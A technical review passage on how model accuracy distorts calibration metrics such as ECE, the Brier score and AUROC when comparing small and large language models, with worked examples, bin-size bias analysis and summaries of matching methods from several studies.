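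$$\mathrm{ECE}(a) = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

The term in brackets can't be negative, so under these conditions higher accuracy can never raise ECE.

For example, models that write only "95%" or "75%" might write "95%" for nine in ten of their right answers and six in ten of their wrong ones. Then μ<sub>1</sub> would be 0.93 and μ<sub>0</sub> would be 0.87.

| Accuracy | Right when confidence is 95% | Right when confidence is 75% | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
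|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 86% | 50% | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.65 |

ECE and the Brier score improve greatly. AUROC stays at 0.65 because it compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong answers, and neither distribution has changed. At about 93% accuracy, both confidence levels become underconfident and the second proposition no longer applies. At 97% accuracy, ECE has risen back to 0.042.

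The improvement in ECE matters to someone using the model. An answer with 95% confidence is right 60% of the time in the first row and 93% of the time in the last, so the more accurate model's confidence is safer to take at face value. But its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy therefore distorts ECE as a comparison of how well two models' confidence does this, but not as an estimate of how far to trust a given model on a given test.

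Higher accuracy can give a model better calibration scores even when its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a small model gets half its answers right, with a confidence of 0.9 in every right answer and 0.5 in every wrong one. A large model gets 90% right, with a confidence of 0.9 in every answer. The large model has the better ECE (0 versus 0.30) and the better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.13). But because it is equally confident in all its answers, only the small model's confidence shows which answers are wrong.

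The shared-distribution assumption is also less neutral than it looks, because it does not hold the confidence on each question fixed. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the small model had a confidence of 0.90 in its right answers and 0.80 in its wrong ones. The large model that became surer of its 30 new right answers fits the assumption, because it also has 0.90 on everything right and 0.80 on everything wrong. The large model with unchanged confidence on every question does not fit, because its 30 new right answers stay at 0.80 and lower its average confidence in right answers to 0.86.

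A comparison based on this assumption gives a model no credit for becoming surer of answers it has newly learned. That is reasonable for testing whether the model has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but less so for testing whether its confidence rises with its knowledge, since a model could learn an answer without becoming surer of it.

Yang and colleagues present the assumption as an illustration and do not claim that real models differ only in accuracy. There are good reasons to expect that they differ in other ways too. The errors that remain after a model improves are probably on harder questions, where its confidence may be lower, or they may be on questions with a tempting wrong answer, where its confidence may be higher. Across 40 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, Yang and colleagues found that larger accuracy gaps went with larger ECE gaps in favor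 of the more accurate model (a correlation of −0.67). The formulas would produce such a pattern, but it would also appear if the more accurate models had learned to judge their answers better.

### Chance gaps in small bins

The formulas so far treat accuracy as known exactly, but an evaluator has to estimate it from a limited number of answers in each bin. Because of this, accuracy affects the calibration scores in a second way.

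Even a perfectly calibrated model with 50% confidence in 100 answers will usually get a few more or a few fewer than 50 right. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with confidence scores resembling those of an image classifier. Across a million samples of 200 answers, sorted into 15 bins, the measured calibration error was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because chance can only increase a bin's error when the true error is zero, but is as likely to shrink a large error as to increase it.

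Accuracy matters because chance has less room to operate when nearly every answer is right. If the true accuracy in a bin is *p* and the bin holds *n* answers, the standard deviation of the observed accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 answers, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is 0.050 when the true accuracy is 0.5 and 0.022 when it is 0.95. The average absolute gap between a calibrated model's confidence and its measured accuracy is about 80% of the standard deviation. The table shows the ECE to expect from perfectly calibrated models whose confidence is about the same for every answer.

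| Answers per bin | Expected ECE at accuracy 0.50 | Expected ECE at accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

With 100 answers per bin, the more accurate model looks better calibrated by about 0.023, although both are perfectly calibrated. The bias is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so it is as small for a calibrated model that is right 5% of the time as for one that is right 95% of the time.

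Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) derive a more general formula in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It applies to the squared gap in a bin, which is easier to analyse than the absolute gap. Let *C* be an answer's confidence, and let *A* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a bin with *n<sub>i</sub>* answers, the measured squared gap exceeds the true one on average by

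$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C,A]\bigr)$$

The first term is the variance of right and wrong outcomes, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95. The second is the variance of confidence within the bin, which is usually small if the bin is narrow. The third reduces the bias when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones in the same bin. If δ is the difference between their mean confidences, the sum in brackets becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2δ) + Var[*C*]. If δ is below one half, the bias falls as accuracy rises above 50%.

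The effect of this bias on a comparison depends on the number of bins, because more bins mean fewer answers in each. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 questions, and neither varies its confidence much. The first has a confidence of 0.51 and a true accuracy of 0.50, and the second has a confidence of 0.98 and a true accuracy of 0.95. The less accurate model is better calibrated, with a true calibration error of 0.01 against 0.03. The evaluator sorts each model's answers by confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of answers.

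| | Expected ECE, 10 bins of 1,000 | Expected ECE, 100 bins of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate model, true error 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| More accurate model, true error 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The less accurate model is better calibrated, and it appears so with 10 bins, but with 100 bins it appears worse. Minderer and colleagues found the same problem with real image classifiers. After temperature scaling, whether ECE rose or fell with accuracy depended on the number of bins.

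Using very few bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin, as they did when three bins were merged in the first worked example. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. They also recommend an estimator that subtracts the part of each bin's gap that is probably due to chance.

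The bias is serious on small tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions that Yang and colleagues use, has only 198 questions. With ten bins of about 20 questions each, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always near 0.5 would have an expected ECE of about 0.09. That is larger than many of the differences between model sizes reported above.

Recalibration also adds random error. Shen used 200 answers for Platt scaling, and an accuracy estimated from that many answers is off by about 2.7 points on average when the true value is 34%, and by about 1.5 points when it is 92%. The gap of about one point in ECE between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models after scaling is therefore little evidence that either is better calibrated.

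### Tests that are too hard or too easy

On a multiple-choice test with *k* options, a model's top answer must have a probability of at least 1/*k*. A model that guesses is right about 1/*k* of the time. When answer-token probabilities are used as confidence, a model at chance can therefore be overconfident or exactly calibrated, but it can't be underconfident, except through sampling noise.

Random variation in its probabilities can make such a model overconfident, even without any mistaken belief. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of four-option questions, and its probabilities vary randomly around 25% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. It picks the option with the highest probability, which averages about 31%, but is right only 25% of the time, so its ECE is about 0.06. Larger random differences between the options would raise the ECE and smaller ones would lower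 it, which may partly explain why ECE fell with model size in the Pythia models on MMLU.

A model that does worse than chance cannot be calibrated on average in this setting. If its accuracy on four-option questions is 22%, its mean confidence must be at least 25%, so its ECE is at least 0.03. Models do score below chance on tests with misleading options. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of Shen's TruthfulQA questions right, while guessing would get roughly 26%. Written confidence has no such minimum, because a model can write "10%" for any answer.

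Easy tests limit how high an overconfident model's ECE can be. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE of at most 1 − *a*, where *a* is its accuracy. This limit is 0.50 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions that a method giving uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

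A highly accurate model can also have a small ECE and still greatly underestimate its error rate. A model with 98% confidence and 96% accuracy has an ECE of 0.02. Its confidence implies two errors in 100 answers, but it makes four. A model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10. Its confidence implies 30 errors, but it makes 40. If someone used confidence to estimate how many errors there were to find, the actual number would be twice the estimate for the first model and a third more than the estimate for the second.

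The limit of 1 − *a* applies only to overconfidence, so an easy test can still reveal underconfidence. When Michael and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell within 20 years of the truth, models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time.

A hospital study shows more clearly what can happen when accuracy is near the ceiling. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) had open models answer questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The calibration test used 1,664 questions with fixed answer options. The table shows five of the models.

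| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.186 | −0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | −0.193 |

An overconfident model with the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B could have an ECE of at most 0.043. Llama's ECE was almost three times as high because it was underconfident. The last four models have nearly the same accuracy, but their ECEs range from 0.039 to 0.193. MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma 3 with the same number of parameters, so neither size nor accuracy explains why MedGemma's ECE was four times as high.

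The two Llama 3.1 models also show that ECE can fall for reasons other than higher accuracy. Both were underconfident, so higher accuracy alone would have made calibration worse. If mean confidence had stayed at the smaller model's 62%, the larger model's ECE would have been about 0.34. ECE instead fell to 0.123 because mean confidence rose by 22 points while accuracy rose by 15. This is better evidence of a change in confidence than a fall in ECE among overconfident models would be. It does not show whether the larger model's confidence better distinguished correct answers from errors, since raising confidence equally on every answer would have increased the mean by the same amount.

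### Good calibration at low accuracy

An inaccurate model can still be well calibrated. If it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE is zero, however low that accuracy is.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested this trick in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They took an image classifier that was right 85.1% of the time, estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images, and used that one number as its confidence on each of 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 0.026. The classifier's answers, and therefore its accuracy, did not change. Its Brier score, calculated over the probabilities of all categories, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275 because the confidence scores no longer distinguished one image from another. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend reporting a score such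 as the Brier score alongside ECE, since accuracy and ECE together cannot reveal the trick.

A theoretical argument suggests that basic calibration may be easy for language models too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study the calibration of the probabilities a base model gives to whole texts. They take all the texts to which the model gives more than a threshold probability, and compare how often these appear in the model's output with how often they appear in the training distribution. The difference, δ (unrelated to the δ in the formula for bins), is their measure of miscalibration.

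A model with no knowledge of a language can achieve a δ of zero by giving every possible text the same probability. No text is then above the threshold that Kalai and colleagues use, so there is no mismatch to measure. A δ of zero is a much weaker requirement than an ECE of zero, because it concerns only one threshold. They compare it to checking a weather forecaster's forecasts only on average, or only on days when the forecast is above one chosen level, instead of checking every level separately.

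They expect training to make δ small for a reason similar to the one Nakkiran and colleagues give for the good calibration of base models. If the texts above the threshold appear too often or too rarely in the model's output, multiplying all their probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions. Training should therefore find that correction, which doesn't require the model to learn which individual texts are true.

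Calibration in this sense can require errors. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering only what it knows and otherwise writing "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the training text.

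OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post announcing the paper, argues that calibration can be easier for a small model. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer every question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how confident to be in each answer. According to OpenAI, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

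The Māori example makes a good case against the idea that self-knowledge must grow with size, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that knows half the answers could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 50%. It would be harder for it to give high confidence to the half it knows and low confidence to the rest. The Brier score distinguishes the two, since it is 0.25 for the uniform 50% and zero if the model gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. A model that knows nothing has no right answers to separate out, so it can be well calibrated without this ability.

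Small models can be poorly calibrated even when good calibration would be easy to achieve. The argument about training applies to base models, and further training can undo the effects it describes. Shen's smallest chat models could have reduced their ECE to almost zero by giving "25%" or "30%" as their confidence in every answer, but they gave numbers around 90%. Their low accuracy turned this high confidence into a large calibration error but did not cause the confidence.

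## Comparisons across many models

Accuracy affects both ECE and the Brier score, so comparing one small model with one large one rarely shows whether size itself affected calibration. A larger collection of models allows a better comparison because accuracy varies among models of similar size. An evaluator can plot each model's calibration score against its accuracy and check whether models of different sizes still differ in calibration at the same accuracy.

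A regression puts a number on those differences. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the share of wrong answers given by model *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its calibration score, the evaluator fits the line

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + r_i$$

The line gives the expected score at each error rate, and the residual *r<sub>i</sub>* is the model's actual score minus the expected score. For ECE and the Brier score, a negative residual means the model did better than expected from its accuracy. If larger models usually had negative residuals, accuracy alone would not explain their better scores.

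### Image classifiers

The most thorough study of this kind, by Minderer and colleagues, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Models in a family share a design but differ in size or training. They tested the models on ImageNet, a set of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and on corrupted and unusual versions of it.

They reported results both before and after temperature scaling, since a general tendency to be too confident or too cautious can hide other differences. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on ordinary photographs. Corruption pushes models towards overconfidence, which offset this underconfidence and made the family look better calibrated on corrupted photographs. After temperature scaling, its calibration got worse with corruption, as it did for every other family.

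With this source of confusion removed, model families with equal accuracy clearly differed in calibration. Vision Transformers, which use the same type of network as language models, were better calibrated than BiT, a family of more traditional image networks. Changing the size of a BiT model could not close the gap. Minderer and colleagues also regressed the Brier score on the error rate, and ranking the families by their residuals gave much the same order.

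Within most families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger model cut the error rate from 19.4% to 11.8%, while ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.017. The sampling bias of binned ECE can't explain this, because at these accuracies it favors the more accurate model. In the one exception, a family trained on social media images and their hashtags, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

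Other ways of improving a model also had different effects on accuracy and calibration. For one BiT model, increasing the training data from 1.3 million to 300 million images raised accuracy but left ECE at 0.0185. Training another BiT model for longer cut its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

On heavily corrupted images, the trend with size reversed in most families, and larger models were better calibrated. These models also lost less accuracy. The researchers had fitted the temperature on ordinary photographs, so a model whose accuracy dropped sharply would become overconfident unless its confidence dropped too. The reversal is a good reason to trust larger models more on unfamiliar images, but it does not show that they are better calibrated at equal accuracy.

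The best temperature for a language model can also vary widely between datasets. A temperature of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and higher values bring it closer to 50%. Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Temperature scaling therefore removes average overconfidence only on data similar to the data used to fit it.

The regression has its own weakness, because calibration scores need not follow a straight line. Minderer and colleagues found that in some families ECE followed a power law of the error rate, *y* = *ax<sup>k</sup>*. The Brier score can also follow a curve. The table shows three invented models, each perfectly calibrated with a single confidence level, and the straight line that best fits them.

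| Error rate | Brier score | Score on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.103 | −0.013 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.183 | +0.027 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.263 | −0.013 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated, but the middle one appears worse calibrated than the others. This matters most when error rates vary widely, as they do among language models.

### Chat models

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) compared 14 chat models on five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The models answered each question under two different prompts, giving almost 600,000 responses, and the probability of the answer token served as the measure of confidence. Average accuracy ranged from 29.1% for Falcon 7B to 86.6% for GPT-4 Turbo.

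Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21 (*p* = 0.47), so if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still arise by chance 47% of the time. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with AUROC, at 0.83. Plaut and colleagues concluded that, with current chat training methods, more capable models will probably be better at separating right answers from wrong ones but not better calibrated.

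The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak, because 14 models are too few to rule out a substantial relationship. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation with ECE runs from about −0.67 to 0.36. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would find a statistically significant result less than half the time. The 14 models also come from only seven series, and models in the same series tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 14 unrelated models would.

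Even so, the simplest arithmetic account does not fit the result well. If all 14 models had the same mean confidence and were overconfident at every level, the correlation would be −1. It was much weaker, so mean confidence must have varied between models and was probably higher in the more accurate ones.

Plaut and colleagues' averages also show how much models with similar accuracy can differ. Each figure in the table is an average over the five tests and both prompts.

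| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 |

Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but the two have nearly the same accuracy and AUROC. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo also have nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs are far apart. Accuracy predicts AUROC fairly well across the whole range, but not for every pair of models.

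For the 12 models of known size, the correlation between size and AUROC was 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may help only by making a model more capable overall. The published averages are consistent with this, since adjusting for accuracy with a linear regression reduces the correlation to about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. But the data are also compatible with a substantial effect of size.

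Other studies have found a clearer link between accuracy and calibration error. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which tests how well language models know relations between things, reports that more accurate models generally had lower calibration error, across several model families and training methods. The paper describes this as a worrying sign that calibration improves mainly because accuracy rises, rather than because models match their confidence to their accuracy better. That may be true, but the same correlation would appear if more accurate models were also better at judging whether their answers are right.

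*Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports even stronger correlations between accuracy and ECE, −1 for Google's Gemini and −0.69 for Anthropic's Claude. However, these correlations are across datasets, not models, so they don't show whether a larger model is better calibrated than a smaller one.

### Why base models can be calibrated at any accuracy

Theory gives a reason to expect little relationship between accuracy and calibration in base models. Base models are trained to minimize log loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Log loss, like the Brier score, is proper, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one.

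A model that minimized a proper loss perfectly would give the true probabilities and so be calibrated, but real models fall short of that. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough. A trained model is close to calibrated if its loss can't be reduced by much by adjusting its probabilities with a function that has no sudden jumps. They also proved the converse, that a nearly calibrated model has little to gain from such adjustments.

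A model with 70% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time is not calibrated. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24 but leaves its accuracy at 60%. A model that is right only 20% of the time can still be calibrated if it gives those answers 20% confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended this argument to questions that a model answers in its own words. They measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agree. They proved that the model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss cannot be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer, by an amount that depends only on how likely that answer is.

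Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds such an adjustment to a model's answer probabilities if it is easy to learn. It may not be easy, because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, the model may have to change the probability of opening words such as "It's" before it reaches the name. They proved that this change needs only a simple addition to the model, provided that the model can estimate how likely it is to give that answer, even if it cannot estimate whether the answer is right.

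A model can often predict its answer to a simple factual question before it starts writing, but it usually can't for a difficult mathematics problem that it has to work through step by step. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for base models that reason first or for chat models trained to maximize reward.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and factual questions. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish full training details. For base models that answered directly, their plots show no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. This is stronger evidence than the weak correlation among the 14 chat models, because nearly all these base models were well calibrated.

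Size could still affect calibration indirectly. In a further test on grade-school mathematics, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was worse where this prediction was harder. Both problems occurred mainly when the models reasoned step by step, but also when the smallest model answered in full sentences. A very small model may therefore be less well calibrated because it cannot anticipate its own answers, but the evidence for this comes from only one of 15 combinations of model and answer style.

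In the settings where the theory did not predict calibration, many models were overconfident. An overconfident model's ECE can be at most 1 − *a*, where *a* is its accuracy, and this limit alone can make ECE fall as accuracy rises. If ECEs were spread evenly between zero and the limit, they would average 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration error beyond the one this limit creates.

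Some models were underconfident instead, especially base models that reasoned through grade-school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the sampled responses. Calibration error tended to fall as these models approached perfect accuracy, but the researchers were not sure that this pattern would hold.

The theory also helps explain why image classifiers differ so much from base language models. Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise, but they often keep training an image classifier as long as it makes fewer errors, even if its loss on new images is rising. This extra training can make the classifier more accurate but worse calibrated.

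The finding is consistent with the improvements in calibration with size that Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues reported, because they measured the probabilities of answer options on multiple-choice tests. But it shows that those improvements do not extend to every measure of confidence, even in base models.

### A correlation in the opposite direction

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had higher expected calibration error (ECE), with an average correlation of 0.760 between accuracy and ECE. The study tested nine chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning problems. Its method traces back from the final answer through the written reasoning to find the words that most influenced the answer, then estimates confidence from the probabilities of those words.

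The way the researchers selected answers probably explains much of this. Before calculating ECE, they sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model, so every model's accuracy in the sample was 50%. This makes accurate models look overconfident even when they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while for another model both figures are 90%. Both have an ECE of zero on the full set, but in the balanced sample their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40.

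The same effect may explain why ECE rose with size in the Llama models. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, ECE was 0.195 at 1 billion parameters, 0.275 at 3 billion and 0.364 at 8 billion. But balancing the sample does not systematically change AUROC, which fell from 0.648 to 0.591 and then 0.587. With this measure of confidence, the larger Llama models were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones on this test.

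Li and colleagues gave all their models the same accuracy by changing which answers counted. Their result shows that equalizing accuracy can introduce a new bias if it counts a larger share of one model's rare errors than of another's.

### Calibration without right answers

Another way to compare calibration separately from accuracy is to use a task with no right answers. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. They compared each model's log loss on text written by people, which measures how improbable that text is under the model on average, with the model's entropy, which measures the same thing for text the model generates. A model is calibrated in this sense if the two are equal.

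The models' entropy was usually too high. It started close to the log loss but grew as the passage got longer. A model that writes one odd word has to continue from it, which makes further odd words more likely. Good calibration on the next token, which Zhu and colleagues found at every size of Pythia, therefore does not guarantee good calibration over a whole passage.

To estimate how scale should affect this, Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified model that goes off track whenever it produces a word it saw only once in training. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common word is proportional to 1/*i<sup>α</sup>*. After training on *m* words, the chance of producing a word seen only once is roughly proportional to

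$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

In ordinary text, *α* is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more training data barely helps, because there are always new rare words to learn. In the programs, *α* was about 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33 and improvement is faster.

The researchers then measured how calibration error changed with size across four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. A negative exponent means larger models had lower calibration error.

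| Text | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 0.09 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the newer families, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the error by about 26% on passages and stories and by about 55% on programs. In the older families, it would make almost no difference on passages and stories. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers used better data towards the end of training, but only the Pythia data are public.

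These results show that larger models can be better calibrated even when there are no right answers to count, though the improvement with size may be slow. They are less useful for judging whether a model is more confident in its true statements than in its false ones. Entropy calibration compares averages over whole texts, so a model could do well on it without making that distinction.

### Size at equal accuracy

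Collecting more models would make the correlations more precise, but it would not fully separate size from other differences between models. A small model that matches a much larger one usually has better training data or a better training method. The Llama pair with almost equal accuracy, for example, consists of a small model and a large one from an earlier generation. Such comparisons will hide a benefit of size if newer training methods also improve calibration, and exaggerate it if those methods make calibration worse.

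Comparing models within one family avoids much of this problem, but accuracy then usually rises with size. Among the chat models Plaut and colleagues tested, Llama 3 70B had an accuracy of 78.4% and an AUROC of 0.817, while the 8B version had 58.6% and 0.712. A regression on these two models could not separate the part of the AUROC difference due to size from the part associated with higher accuracy.

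Two models with equal accuracy can also get different questions right. If each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, they may share as few as 20 correct answers. One may make its errors on questions where it is easy to be unsure, and the other on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Their average scores could then differ even if both would have the same confidence whenever they gave the same answer to the same question.

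## Matching models on their right and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to compare small and large models at equal accuracy, by matching pairs of models on their right and wrong answers. Much of the larger models' advantage disappeared, but part of that drop is an artifact of the matching.

### Three ways to match two models

Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if a model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. The simplest of the three comparisons uses only questions on which models A and B have the same outcome, so that both are right or both are wrong:

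$$D = \{\, i : z_i^{A} = z_i^{B} \,\}$$

Both models have the same accuracy on these shared outcomes, and the evaluator calculates their ECE and Brier scores as usual.

Reweighting keeps all the answers but changes how much each one counts. If A has accuracy *a<sub>A</sub>*, higher than B's accuracy *a<sub>B</sub>*, each of A's answers gets the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

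If model A is 80% accurate and model B is 50% accurate, each of A's right answers gets a weight of 0.625 and each of its wrong answers gets 2.5. On a test of 100 questions, A's 80 right answers then count as 50, and so do its 20 wrong ones. B's answers keep their normal weight.

The last comparison puts both models' answers to each question into a shared pool *U<sub>i</sub>* and asks each model to rate every answer in it. If *e<sub>i</sub>(s)* is a model's confidence that answer *s* is right, and *y<sub>i</sub>(s)* is 1 or 0 depending on whether it is, the Brier score is

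$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |U_i|}\sum_i \sum_{s \in U_i} \bigl(e_i(s) - y_i(s)\bigr)^2$$

Because both models rate the same answers, the share of right ones is the same for both, without any selection or reweighting.

The earlier example with 100 questions shows what matching can detect. The small model got 50 right and the large one got 80, with three possibilities for the large model's confidence.

| | Raw ECE | ECE on shared outcomes | ECE reweighted to 50% accuracy |
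|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| Large model, confidence unchanged | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.394 |
| Large model, surer of its new right answers | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| Large model, also less sure of its errors | 0.140 | 0.157 | 0.200 |

Both kinds of matching clearly distinguish the large model with unchanged confidence from the one with lower confidence in its wrong answers, which raw ECE cannot do. But matching on shared outcomes leaves out the 30 questions that only the large model gets right, so it can't show whether an increase in confidence on those answers was justified.

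### Reversals in up to half of the comparisons

Yang and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger chat model from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They tested the models on factual questions from FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500), and on reasoning questions from GPQA Diamond (198), the reasoning part of LiveBench (200) and the computer science, chemistry and physics parts of MMLU-Pro (2,841).

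They measured verbalized confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten sampled responses. For the first two, the model rated its answer with its full response in context.

A size comparison counted as a ranking reversal if the model with the better raw score had the worse score after matching. Reversals occurred in 0% to 53% of size comparisons, depending on the setting. The highest rates mostly came from reweighting and shared outcomes.

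The results for verbalized confidence on TriviaQA show how matching can change the ranking of the two Qwen2.5 models.

| Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| Raw ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| ECE on shared outcomes | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| ECE after reweighting | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| ECE on the shared pool | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model has clearly better raw ECE. It is no longer better on shared outcomes, is much worse after reweighting, and is better again on the shared pool.

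Similar reversals occurred on tasks with partial credit. Yang and colleagues asked the same two models what share of a prompt's instructions they had followed, or what share of a programming problem's test cases their code would pass. The larger model's raw ECE was better by 0.058 on the instructions and 0.080 on the programs. On shared outcomes and after reweighting, the smaller model's ECE was better on both tasks, by 0.031 to 0.085.

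The reversal rates are imprecise because three model pairs and five datasets give only 15 comparisons per setting. A rate of 53% means eight reversals. Even if the 15 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 27% to 79%, and comparisons that share a model pair are not independent.

The study's correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and ECE gaps is calculated from 40 data points, only 15 of which compare model sizes. The other 25 compare the same model with and without step-by-step thinking, or at high and low reasoning effort, so the correlation is mostly evidence about reasoning modes.

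Some reversals could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled their questions and recalculated every score. Of all 720 comparisons, including those of reasoning modes, 265 were reversals, and 122 of these persisted in at least 95% of the samples. For ECE, at least one kind of matching reversed the raw ranking in 86 of 120 cases. When the researchers required both the raw gap and the matched gap to be clearly different from zero, the number fell to 31.

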